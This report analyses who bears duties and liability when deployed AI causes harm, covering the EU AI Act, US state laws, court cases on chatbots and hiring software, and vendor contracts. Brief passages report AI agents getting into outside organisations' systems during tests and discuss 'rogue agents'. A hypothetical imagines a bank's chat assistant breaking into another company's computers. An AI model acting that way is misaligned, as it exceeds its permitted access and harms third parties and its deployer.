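### How the bank could become a provider

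Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A provider has many more duties than a deployer, including maintaining a quality management system and technical documentation, having the system formally assessed for compliance with the Act, and registering it in an EU database. Three versions of the bank's loan screening show when a deployer takes over these duties.

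If the bank uses the screener as sold, the vendor remains the provider and the bank remains a deployer. But if the bank renames the screener after itself, it becomes the provider, even though the software is unchanged. The bank and the vendor can divide the work differently by contract.

**The bank fine-tunes the model.** Suppose the bank trains the screener's model further on its own past applications. If the vendor didn't plan for this training in its original assessment, and the training affects whether the screener complies with the Act, it is a substantial modification and the bank would become the provider of its version. If the vendor designed and assessed the screener with such training in mind, the bank would probably remain a deployer.

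A separate test determines whether the bank also becomes the provider of a general-purpose model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens if the further training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Training computation is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the pieces of text that the model processes. Take a model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a bank with 100,000 old applications of 10,000 tokens each:

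- Original training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ calculations
- The bank's training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ calculations

A third of the computation the developer used is 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 5,000 times what the bank used. If the bank can't find out the developer's figure, the guidelines substitute fixed thresholds, the lowest of which is still more than 50 times the bank's figure. So the bank could become the provider of the loan screener while staying far below the threshold for becoming the provider of the model.

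This test is simple, but computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. A company that used a little fine-tuning to remove a model's safety training would still be far below the threshold.

Suppose the bank has no loan screener but pays for a general chatbot to help staff write letters. A manager then starts pasting in loan applications and asking for a score from 0 to 100. The chatbot wasn't high-risk before, but credit scoring is a high-risk purpose, so the bank becomes the provider. The bank may not realise this if the manager hasn't told anyone. Outsiders may not notice either, because a provider can carry out the compliance assessment for credit scoring itself.

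Normally the original provider has to help a company that takes over its role. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. So if the chatbot's terms prohibit credit scoring, the bank must fulfil all of a provider's duties without a right to the information it needs to do so.

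This rule is harsh but seems right, because the chatbot's developer can't prepare documentation for every use it has forbidden, and the bank could have bought a product made for lending. The rule works less well if developers prohibit lending in their terms as a precaution while their sales staff encourage banks to use the product that way.

### Laws for developers of the most capable models

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to a small group of developers. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's act is similar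 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, according to the Taiwanese news article *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026).

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

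None of these measures gives the bank any duties as a deployer. They mostly bind companies that already have a grade in the AI Safety Index, and they cover risks similar to those in the index. SB 53 would require a developer to report a model that helped someone cause mass deaths, but not one that misread thousands of tax returns.

### Colorado's law on important decisions

Colorado passed a much broader AI law in 2024 but never enforced it. Critics objected to its scope, its burden on businesses and its uncertain requirements, according to Byte Back (2026). In May 2026, weeks before the 2024 law was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

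Colorado's new law dropped several duties that would have helped loan applicants. Deployers no longer have to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments or report discrimination to the attorney general. According to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), neither developers nor deployers have a general duty of care to avoid discrimination by algorithms, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

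The remaining requirements give an applicant a fairly good chance of finding out what happened. Suppose the bank refused the translator in Colorado in 2027. It would have had to tell her beforehand that it uses automated technology. Within 30 days of the refusal, it would have to describe the screener's role in plain language and tell her how to request more information, such as the version number and the kinds of data used. She could also ask the bank to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision.

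The human reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must look at the relevant original evidence rather than simply accept the screener's output. A loan officer who opened the translator's tax returns would see the $52,000. However, the bank has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It might also argue that $31,000 is a correct average and therefore not wrong data.

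The law also requires developers to notify deployers within a reasonable time of any change likely to materially affect the system's output. Developers must keep version identifiers and change logs for three years, and deployers must also keep records for three years. These records would help settle most disputes like the translator's.

But Colorado's unusual definition of a developer includes the vendor that sells the loan screener. It excludes a company whose component ends up in such a product without its knowledge, which could describe the developer of the underlying model. The vendor would then have to tell the bank about changes, even though no one would have to tell the vendor about them.

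The attorney general's proposed rules would close part of this gap. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a vendor that builds on someone else's covered technology to make reasonable efforts to obtain the legally required documentation and pass it on. The August draft's example is a company that builds an application on outside language models. A developer could withhold information only if it was a trade secret or legally protected, and would have to give the legal basis. The vendor's duty to obtain documentation would help only if the model's developer had to produce it.

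Under the EU rules, the bank that uses a general chatbot for credit scoring takes on the provider's duties, even though it may lack the information needed to meet them. In Colorado, the bank would be a deployer but not a developer, because it made the change for its own internal use. The chatbot's developer would owe no documentation for a use it had prohibited, so nobody would have the equivalent of the provider's duties.

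Most hospitals are exempt from the main duties unless they use AI in employment decisions, but they must give patients a general notice about advanced technologies. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, a company normally has 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, if correction is possible. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, based on two-fifths of one employee's time, so the state is unlikely to inspect many banks.

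A lawsuit by xAI may also delay enforcement. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) reports that the pause on enforcing the 2024 law lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a motion from xAI. xAI won't file that motion until 28 days after the attorney general finishes the rules for that law or its successor. If the pause also covers the new law, enforcement can't begin on 1 January.

California's rules on automated decisions, which are separate from SB 53, take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. They do apply to deployers, but only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, so many systems may fall outside them (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

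### South Korea and other countries

South Korea's framework act on AI, in force since January 2026, places duties on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. If the AI is "high-impact", which includes AI used for loan screening, they have to manage its risks, keep a person in charge, document what they have done and tell users about the AI in advance. They only have to make an effort to assess its impact on people's rights.

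South Korean civil-society groups objected that the users the act protects are often hospitals, financial companies and public bodies, rather than the patients and applicants those organisations make decisions about. If "user" is read that way, a bank that bought an AI system to screen loan applicants would receive a notice from the vendor but might have no duties to the applicants under the act.

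Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. The duties mostly fell on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms, often because an older law already regulated those companies. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. The public ratings, by contrast, focus mostly on developers.

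### Duties that nobody holds

The table shows who holds each of four basic duties under each measure. A dagger (†) marks a duty whose holder may lack the information to fulfil it.

| Measure | Assess risks | Inform affected people | Keep records | Report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider†; some deployers† | Deployer | Provider and deployer | Provider and deployer† |
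| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Provider, for the most capable models | **Nobody** | Provider | Provider, for the most capable models |
| California, New York and Illinois laws on the most capable models | Developer, with a yearly outside audit in Illinois | **Nobody** | Developer, in part | Developer, at least in California and New York |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The six signatories | Not among the reported terms | Not among the reported terms | Not among the reported terms |
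| Colorado SB 26-189 | **Nobody** | Deployer† | Developer (including the vendor) and deployer | **Nobody** |
| South Korea's framework act | Companies offering high-impact AI | The same companies, but they inform users | The same companies | **Nobody**, as a general duty |

Under EU law, the vendor may have the hardest task, because it has to show that the data behind a high-risk system are good enough, although the developer chose most of them. The Act tries to solve this by requiring a written agreement in which the developer promises the necessary information and access. In July 2026 the EU made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, but for loan screeners the duty applies only from December 2027. Even then, a small vendor can't easily dictate terms to OpenAI, and the AI Office's planned template contract terms will be voluntary.

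Under Colorado's law, the bank has to give an applicant the version number and similar details only to the extent that the developer has supplied them. The bank can't be punished for details the developer didn't supply. This is fair to the bank but doesn't help the applicant get the missing information.

No law in the table requires anyone to add up small errors. Schwab and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act has a way to combine related incidents that are each too minor to report, and they found the same gap across their sample. Near misses don't have to be reported either. The loan screener could misread 100 files a year for five years without any of the 500 errors being reported to an authority.

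The public would also learn little about the bank. The bank sends its EU impact assessment to an authority but doesn't have to publish it. Vendors register high-risk systems in the EU database, but only public bodies have to register that they use one. A rater could therefore look up the loan screener there but couldn't find out which banks use it.

### The argument over deployer duties

Businesses argue that these laws place too many demands on companies that only use AI. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado's draft rules go beyond the statute and impose requirements that companies can't put into practice. The state hasn't published an estimate of what compliance would cost, and final rules would appear only shortly before they took effect. The attorney general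 has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that the promise isn't binding. The Chamber wants companies to have at least twelve months to prepare. Technology and banking groups have made similar requests, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

The complaint about time is reasonable, since a bank can't finish designing its notices before it knows what they have to contain. There is also a good argument against giving deployers duties that require knowledge of the model, because a small lender can't describe training data it has never seen. If the law required it to, the lender would probably just repeat the vendor's marketing material.

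Consumer advocates want stronger rules, and the privacy group EPIC argued for them in October with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. A strong argument for their position is that the duties left in Colorado's law mostly concern things the deployer controls. The bank knows that it uses a screener and at what threshold, and it can ask a loan officer to review a file. Existing discrimination law is also of limited help to an applicant who doesn't know that software refused her.

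These duties needn't be expensive either. Suppose the bank refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 applicants a year and one in ten of them asks for a review. If each review takes half an hour, loan officers would spend 150 hours a year on them. The bank would also have to pay for notices, training and record-keeping, so the Chamber is right to ask for a proper estimate. But catching refusals like the translator's is worth 150 hours of work, and some of the applicants approved after a review would be profitable customers.

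## Who is liable in court when deployed AI causes harm

AI statutes mostly set out what companies must do before anything goes wrong. If the translator wants compensation for the loan she didn't get, she will probably have to sue. Few courts have ruled on harm from AI, and they have mostly applied law much older than AI.

### Five routes to compensation

Claimants usually rely on one or more of five kinds of claim, though the details vary between countries.

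| Route | Whom it can reach | What the claimant has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any company that owed the claimant a duty of care | The company was less careful than a reasonable one would have been, and this caused a loss |
| Product liability | The maker of a product or of a part in it, and sometimes the importer or seller | The product was defective and the defect caused injury or damage; the claimant often needn't prove carelessness |
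| Discrimination law | The employer or lender that made the decision, and perhaps a vendor that made it on their behalf | The company treated the claimant worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or age, or (under some laws) used a method that put the claimant's group at an unjustified disadvantage |
| Misrepresentation | Whoever made a false statement | The claimant reasonably relied on the statement and lost money; often also that the company made it carelessly |
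| Liability for agents | A company that had someone else act for it | The agent did something wrong while acting for the company |

The translator would struggle with all five. She lost money rather than her health or property, and courts in many countries rarely award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. Product liability normally excludes such losses too. She would have no discrimination claim unless the screener disadvantaged a protected group, such as women or older people. The bank didn't mislead her, unless its refusal letter gave a false reason. Even if the vendor acted as the bank's agent, she would have to show that the vendor had wronged her in one of the other four ways.

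A customer who lost money because the bank's chat assistant gave her the wrong fees would have a much better case.

### Companies that blamed their chatbots

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", according to *AI and Liability*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (Schneier, 2026).

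In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline was as responsible for its chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website. Because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the answers accurate, it had to pay Moffatt, a customer, about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt sued only the airline, so the tribunal had no reason to decide whether a chatbot supplier should bear part of the loss.

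In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, considered a case about a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. When someone asked whether the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes, though neither had completed any specialist training. Aesthetify told the court that an outside contractor had built, configured and trained the chatbot, using only texts from the company, none of which contained the false claim.

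The court held Aesthetify liable anyway, in a judgment that the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online. After the first complaint, the company had stopped the false answers by telling the chatbot to reply neutrally to questions about specialists and adding a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The judges concluded that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot and could easily have made the same changes before launch. They added that it was also responsible for its contractor's work. By this reasoning, the example bank would be liable for its chat assistant's false claims about the bank's products, because it can adjust the vendor's settings or ask for changes.

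The consumer association sued to stop the false claims, so no patient received compensation. The judges also did not need to decide whether Aesthetify could recover its costs from the contractor. They allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be starting to hold companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. This overstates the Canadian case, which depended on the airline's lack of care. DLA Piper found no similar American decision as of June 2026.

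California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, rules out Air Canada's argument. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It may still present evidence that another company was partly at fault, so the bank could argue that the vendor was partly at fault.

### Google's AI summaries

Google lost a case about its AI search summaries in Munich on 28 May 2026. Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of a local publisher's online shop. Users who accepted the suggestion got an AI summary that answered yes and falsely linked the publisher to dubious companies. The article that the summary cited as its main source didn't mention the publisher.

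German courts normally require a search engine to act only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation, because it merely helps people find other people's pages. The Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) refused to apply this rule to Google's AI summary. It held that the summary was Google's own statement, since the AI had worded and organised it independently and it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) calls this "authorship rather than retrieval". Google says its summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

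The court's best argument was that if Google were responsible only for obvious violations, the publisher might have had nobody to sue. The publisher couldn't sue the websites the summary drew on, because they hadn't made the false claims.

The ruling doesn't divide liability between a developer and a deployer, because Google both built and deployed the system. Some commentators still read it as a general rule for any company that uses generative AI, but the judges reasoned that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. At the bank, the vendor and developer also influence what the chat assistant tells customers.

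The ruling is also provisional. The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but it awarded no damages. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it intends to appeal. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) reports that, days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as Google's own commercial statements, reasoning that users understand the content comes from other websites. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition rather than a company's reputation, so both decisions could stand, but their reasoning is hard to reconcile.

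Schneier and Sanders estimate that Google produces 16,000 wrong AI summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and 5 trillion searches a year. The estimate assumes that every search produces an AI summary, so the real number is lower, but it is probably still large enough for Google to face many more claims.

### Suing the vendor instead of the employers

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in the US in 2023 (*Mobley v. Workday*), claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

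American laws against discrimination in hiring cover employers and their agents. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let a lawsuit against the software vendor Workday continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed it part of their hiring. Under this theory the employers would remain liable too, because a company is normally liable for work it gives to an agent. Applicants could also sue the vendor, and one such lawsuit could cover decisions at hundreds of employers.

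In June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. She also criticised the company's argument that California's civil rights laws didn't apply, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

The parties are now arguing over whether applicants can sue as a group. In 2025 the judge provisionally let applicants join a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide groups of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age claim and reject the other groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both requests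 on 9 March 2027.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each employer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also points out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that didn't. Workday is right that a rejection alone doesn't show that the software had any effect, but its comparison doesn't rule one out, because it covers only unsuccessful applicants and not the share of applicants each employer rejected.

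No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and the case does not directly concern companies that train general-purpose models. The agency theory might fit the loan screener's vendor better than it fits Workday. Workday says recruiters decide whom to reject, whereas the bank automatically refuses applicants who score below a threshold. The vendor could reply that the bank chose that threshold.

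### The EU's new product liability rules

Claims over physical injury will soon be easier to bring in Europe. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes software a product, so its maker can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. The directive covers AI systems and software that runs over the internet (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024). Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*).

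Suppose a patient arrives at a European hospital one evening with a stroke. The hospital's software marks her brain scan as normal, so no radiologist looks at it until the next morning, and she suffers lasting damage. She can sue the software's maker, but she has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury, and the maker has the software's test results, which she needs to prove this.

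The directive helps her in two ways. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the software was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The software broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent this kind of harm.
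- It obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If the technology is so complex that the injured person would still find proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the product is likely defective or that the defect likely caused her injury. The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

She can also sue the developer of a defective model inside the product, because the directive makes component manufacturers liable. A maker can't avoid liability by showing that the software worked when sold if a later update under its control introduced the defect. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. According to Byte Back, claims normally expire after ten years, or 25 if an injury takes a long time to appear.

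A hospital that only uses the software isn't its manufacturer, so the patient would have to sue the hospital under national law, probably for negligence in leaving her scan until morning. The directive makes it easier to sue companies that build AI, but it does little for people harmed by how a deployer uses it.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or the loss of data they don't use for work. If the translator had applied from Ireland, she couldn't have used it, because a refused loan is a purely financial loss. A grid operator that lost money because of a bad forecast couldn't use it either.

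In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered more claims against deployers. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive would have let courts order deployers as well as makers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did. These rules would have helped the translator find out why her income was wrong, but whether she could claim for a purely financial loss would still have depended on national law.

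After several incidents in which AI agents reportedly got into outside organisations' systems during tests, some members of the European Parliament want new liability rules. Jahangir interviewed one of them, Brando Benifei, about the gaps left by the withdrawn directive. In the same programme, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that individuals and businesses aren't fully protected when large companies' experiments go wrong. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Companies can be punished under the Act for breaking its rules, but it doesn't provide compensation for victims.

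### The American dispute over lawsuits and new rules

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

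It is unclear whether existing law can settle who is liable when deployed AI causes harm. Eastland reports that few precedents establish who pays for harm by an AI agent or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. Congress is drafting bills on the subject, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

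Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want to hold developers and users of advanced AI liable for its misuse under civil and criminal law. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. Unlike most state laws on advanced AI, such a rule could apply to a bank that bought an agent as well as to the company that trained it.

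*Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rejected the idea that AI agents "break loose" with wills of their own at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Ferguson compared agents to tools, saying that when a tool does what somebody tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews of the records showed the systems following instructions. Reuters took his remarks to be about developers that give agents instructions, but Hennis points out that when a company deploys an agent, its own staff often give the instructions.

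These were comments at a conference, not an FTC rule, but they fit Ferguson's earlier position. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that in 2024 Ferguson opposed penalising Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, for fake reviews its customers could write with it.

Making the person who gave the instruction liable works well if a bank tells an agent to collect debts by threatening people, but less well for mistakes nobody asked for. For example, if a model update led to the translator being refused, Ferguson's principle wouldn't settle who should pay her.

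### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the economic argument that the party that can avoid a harm most cheaply should pay for it. If that party has to pay compensation, it will prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less.

Suppose 100 banks use loan screeners built on the same model. Each bank wrongly refuses 30 people a year, who each lose $2,000 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. The harm is $60,000 per bank, or $6 million in total. A bank could have loan officers review each of its 3,000 refusals for ten minutes, which would take 500 hours and cost $30,000 at $60 an hour. Assume the officers catch every error. The developer could prevent the same errors by improving how its model reads tax returns, at a cost of $5 million a year.

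Suppose the model has another fault, which lets outsiders retrieve applicants' documents from the developer's servers. The expected harm is again $60,000 a year per bank, but no loan officer can prevent it. A bank could protect its applicants only by giving up the model, which would cost it $400,000 a year. The developer could fix the fault for $1 million a year.

| Yearly amounts | Wrongful refusals | Leaked documents |
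|---|---|---|
| Harm if nobody acts | $6 million | $6 million |
| Cost if all 100 banks prevent it | $3 million | $40 million |
| Cost if the developer prevents it | $5 million | $1 million |
| Who should be liable? | The banks | The developer |

If the banks were liable for the leaks, each would rather pay $60,000 in compensation than $400,000 to stop using the model, so the leaks would continue. If the developer were liable, it would spend $1 million to fix the fault rather than pay $6 million in compensation, and the leaks would stop. The banks could in theory jointly pay the developer to fix the fault, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

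Whether the banks or the developer can prevent wrongful refusals more cheaply depends on how many banks use the model. Each additional bank adds $30,000 to the total cost of checking files by hand, while the developer's cost of fixing the model stays at $5 million, so the developer can prevent the errors more cheaply once at least 167 banks use it. A judge hearing one applicant's claim against one bank is unlikely to know how many other banks have the same problem or what a fix would cost the developer. Without good logs, the judge may not be able to tell what caused the error.

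Aesthetify's case is easier, because one instruction and a filter were enough to fix the chatbot. The Hamm judges gave weight to how easily the company could have prevented the false answers, though they didn't use the economic argument.

The argument also depends on harmed people claiming compensation. If only one in ten wrongly refused applicants finds out and sues successfully, the bank can expect to pay $6,000 a year, so skipping the $30,000 checks saves it money. This is a serious problem for the administration's preference for lawsuits over rules. Most people in the translator's position would never learn that the screener had their income wrong unless a law required the bank to tell them how it made the decision.

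### Treating AI as the deployer's agent

Schneier and Sanders argue that AI agents "are agents of the person or organization that deploys them", and that the law should treat them that way. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their mistakes. If using AI excused a company from liability, it would have a reason to replace its staff with AI even if the AI did worse work.

This is a sensible answer to arguments like Air Canada's, and it is convenient for customers. But the comparison with human agents is less helpful in unusual cases. An employer normally isn't liable for an employee's actions that have nothing to do with the job. Suppose the bank's chat assistant, which is supposed to refund fees, breaks into another company's computers. If the courts applied the ordinary limits of agency law, the bank might escape liability for its AI's most serious act. Schneier and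 Sanders presumably don't want that outcome, so they would need a stricter rule for AI than the one for employees.

The agency view also makes the bank liable for faults that only the developer can fix, such as the leaked documents. Its supporters could answer that the bank should compensate its customers first and then recover the money from the developer. That would be fair to the customers, and it would still put pressure on the developer if the bank's contract allows the recovery.

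Holding the deployer liable does not necessarily protect its suppliers. Under ordinary agency law, an agent and the company it acts for can both be liable for the agent's wrongdoing, which is why Mobley could sue Workday without suing the employers.

### The case for joint liability

Under joint liability, a victim can recover the full loss from any one of the companies responsible, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. Suppose a court finds the hospital 30% responsible and the software maker 70% responsible for the stroke patient's €100,000 loss, and the maker has gone bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, she gets €30,000. Under joint liability, the hospital pays her the full €100,000 and has to try to recover €70,000 from the maker.

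The main argument for joint liability is that the companies are much better able than the patient to work out who caused the harm. They have the logs and contracts, while the patient may not know that a separate developer exists. Joint liability would also give a deployer a reason to choose solvent suppliers and keep records of what they supplied. The EU's product liability directive already makes companies jointly liable when more than one is liable under it, such as the maker of the stroke software and the developer of a defective model inside it. National law decides whether the hospital shares that liability.

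Joint liability can make a company pay for much more than its share of the fault. If a small lender goes bankrupt after unlawfully refusing loans to thousands of people, a developer that was 5% responsible might have to compensate all of them. Many American states have restricted joint liability for this reason, for example by applying it only to defendants with a large share of the fault. A developer that expects to pay for its customers' mistakes may also raise prices, refuse to serve small lenders, or use its contracts to pass the cost back to customers.

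## How contracts and insurance shift the loss

Developers' standard contracts already pass much of the cost of mistakes to their customers. A court decides who has to compensate the victim, but the company that pays may recover some of the money from a supplier or an insurer. How much it can recover from a supplier depends mainly on two clauses in their contract, the indemnity and the liability cap. An indemnity is a promise to cover certain losses of the other party, and a liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other.

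### What developers promise their business customers

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025. OpenAI's January 2026 version kept the cap and the clause on updates, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of outputs | No promise | No promise, though the service must broadly match its documentation |
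| Liability cap | Fees for the previous 12 months | The same, but with no cap for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct |
| Losses the developer covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Losses the customer covers | Claims related to its inputs, or to use that breaks the developer's rules | Claims related to its content or its own applications, or to use that breaks the agreement |
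| Notice of changes | 30 days for prices and terms | 14 days for prices; for updates to the service, only if they materially reduce what it can do |
| Audit | No right for the customer | A copy of the latest security audit, at most once a year |

Anthropic leaves customers to judge whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first. Customers must also warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. That warning fits poorly with the example bank's chat assistant, because people ask it about fees to avoid looking them up. The warning also may not protect the bank in court. Air Canada lost its case even though another page of its website gave the correct rule.

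The developers' indemnities wouldn't help with the translator's refused loan. They would help if the bank's marketing team used a model to write a leaflet and a competitor claimed that the text infringed its copyright, though the exceptions are wide. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, exclude output that the customer has modified or combined with other companies' products, as most vendors do. Google Cloud offers similar indemnities for its training data and its models' output.

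Customers could have to pay far more under the indemnities they give developers. Under OpenAI's agreement, the vendor of a loan screener has to cover other people's claims against OpenAI related to the screener, even if the vendor followed every rule. If the translator sued OpenAI, the vendor could have to pay. Anthropic's clause is narrower, but it covers claims related to the customer's inputs, which include a misread tax return. The liability cap doesn't apply to these indemnities. A sensible vendor would try to pass the risk on in its own contract with the bank.

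The vendor could not have relied on either contract for notice of the kind of update that could have changed the translator's income. Anthropic's terms don't promise notice before a model changes. OpenAI promises notice of updates that materially reduce functionality, which a new way of averaging incomes doesn't obviously do. If OpenAI did send a notice, the vendor would have five business days to decide whether to leave, which is hardly enough time to retest a loan screener.

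Customers also have few rights to inspect what they buy, although Anthropic can ask them for information about how they use its models. Google Cloud lets customers benchmark its services themselves, but not through a third party. A bank that wanted an outside firm to test an assistant built on Google's models would first have to find out whether the test counted as benchmarking.

The bank should also check whether its supplier uses a preview, a model that the developer offers before general release. Google Cloud extends its generative AI indemnity to generally available versions of its main models, but it gives no indemnity for previews. It may change previews without notice and generally limits its liability for them to $25,000. It also tells customers not to process personal data with previews unless it has stated otherwise. The previews in Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative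 AI Preview Products* include prominent models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### A $30 million loss under a $2 million contract

Suppose the bank pays its vendor $2 million a year for the chat assistant, under a contract with the same kind of cap. After a model update, the assistant tells 60,000 customers that they can close a fixed-term savings account early without a charge. Each of them loses $500, and the bank compensates them in full, for a total of $30 million.

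The bank can recover at most $2 million from the vendor, so it bears at least $28 million, or 93% of the loss. It might recover nothing. If the vendor never promised accurate answers, it may not have broken the contract. The vendor could also argue that the compensation is an indirect loss, a category that both developers' terms largely exclude.

The vendor faces the same problem with the developer. If the vendor pays the developer $500,000 a year, it can recover at most that amount and must cover the other $1.5 million itself. If the update misled customers at ten such banks, the vendor would owe $20 million, could still recover only $500,000, and might well go bankrupt.

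Different terms would change the result considerably. The table assumes that the bank can prove its claim and can't legally pass on any fine.

| Terms and circumstances | Vendor pays | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 12 months' fees | $2 million | $28 million |
| Cap of five times the yearly fee | $10 million | $20 million |
| Uncapped indemnity for the vendor's share of fault, with the vendor 60% at fault | $18 million | $12 million |
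| The same indemnity, but the vendor has only $5 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| Cap of 12 months' fees, and a regulator fines the bank $10 million | $2 million | $38 million |
| Uncapped indemnity (60% fault), and the same fine | $18 million | $22 million |

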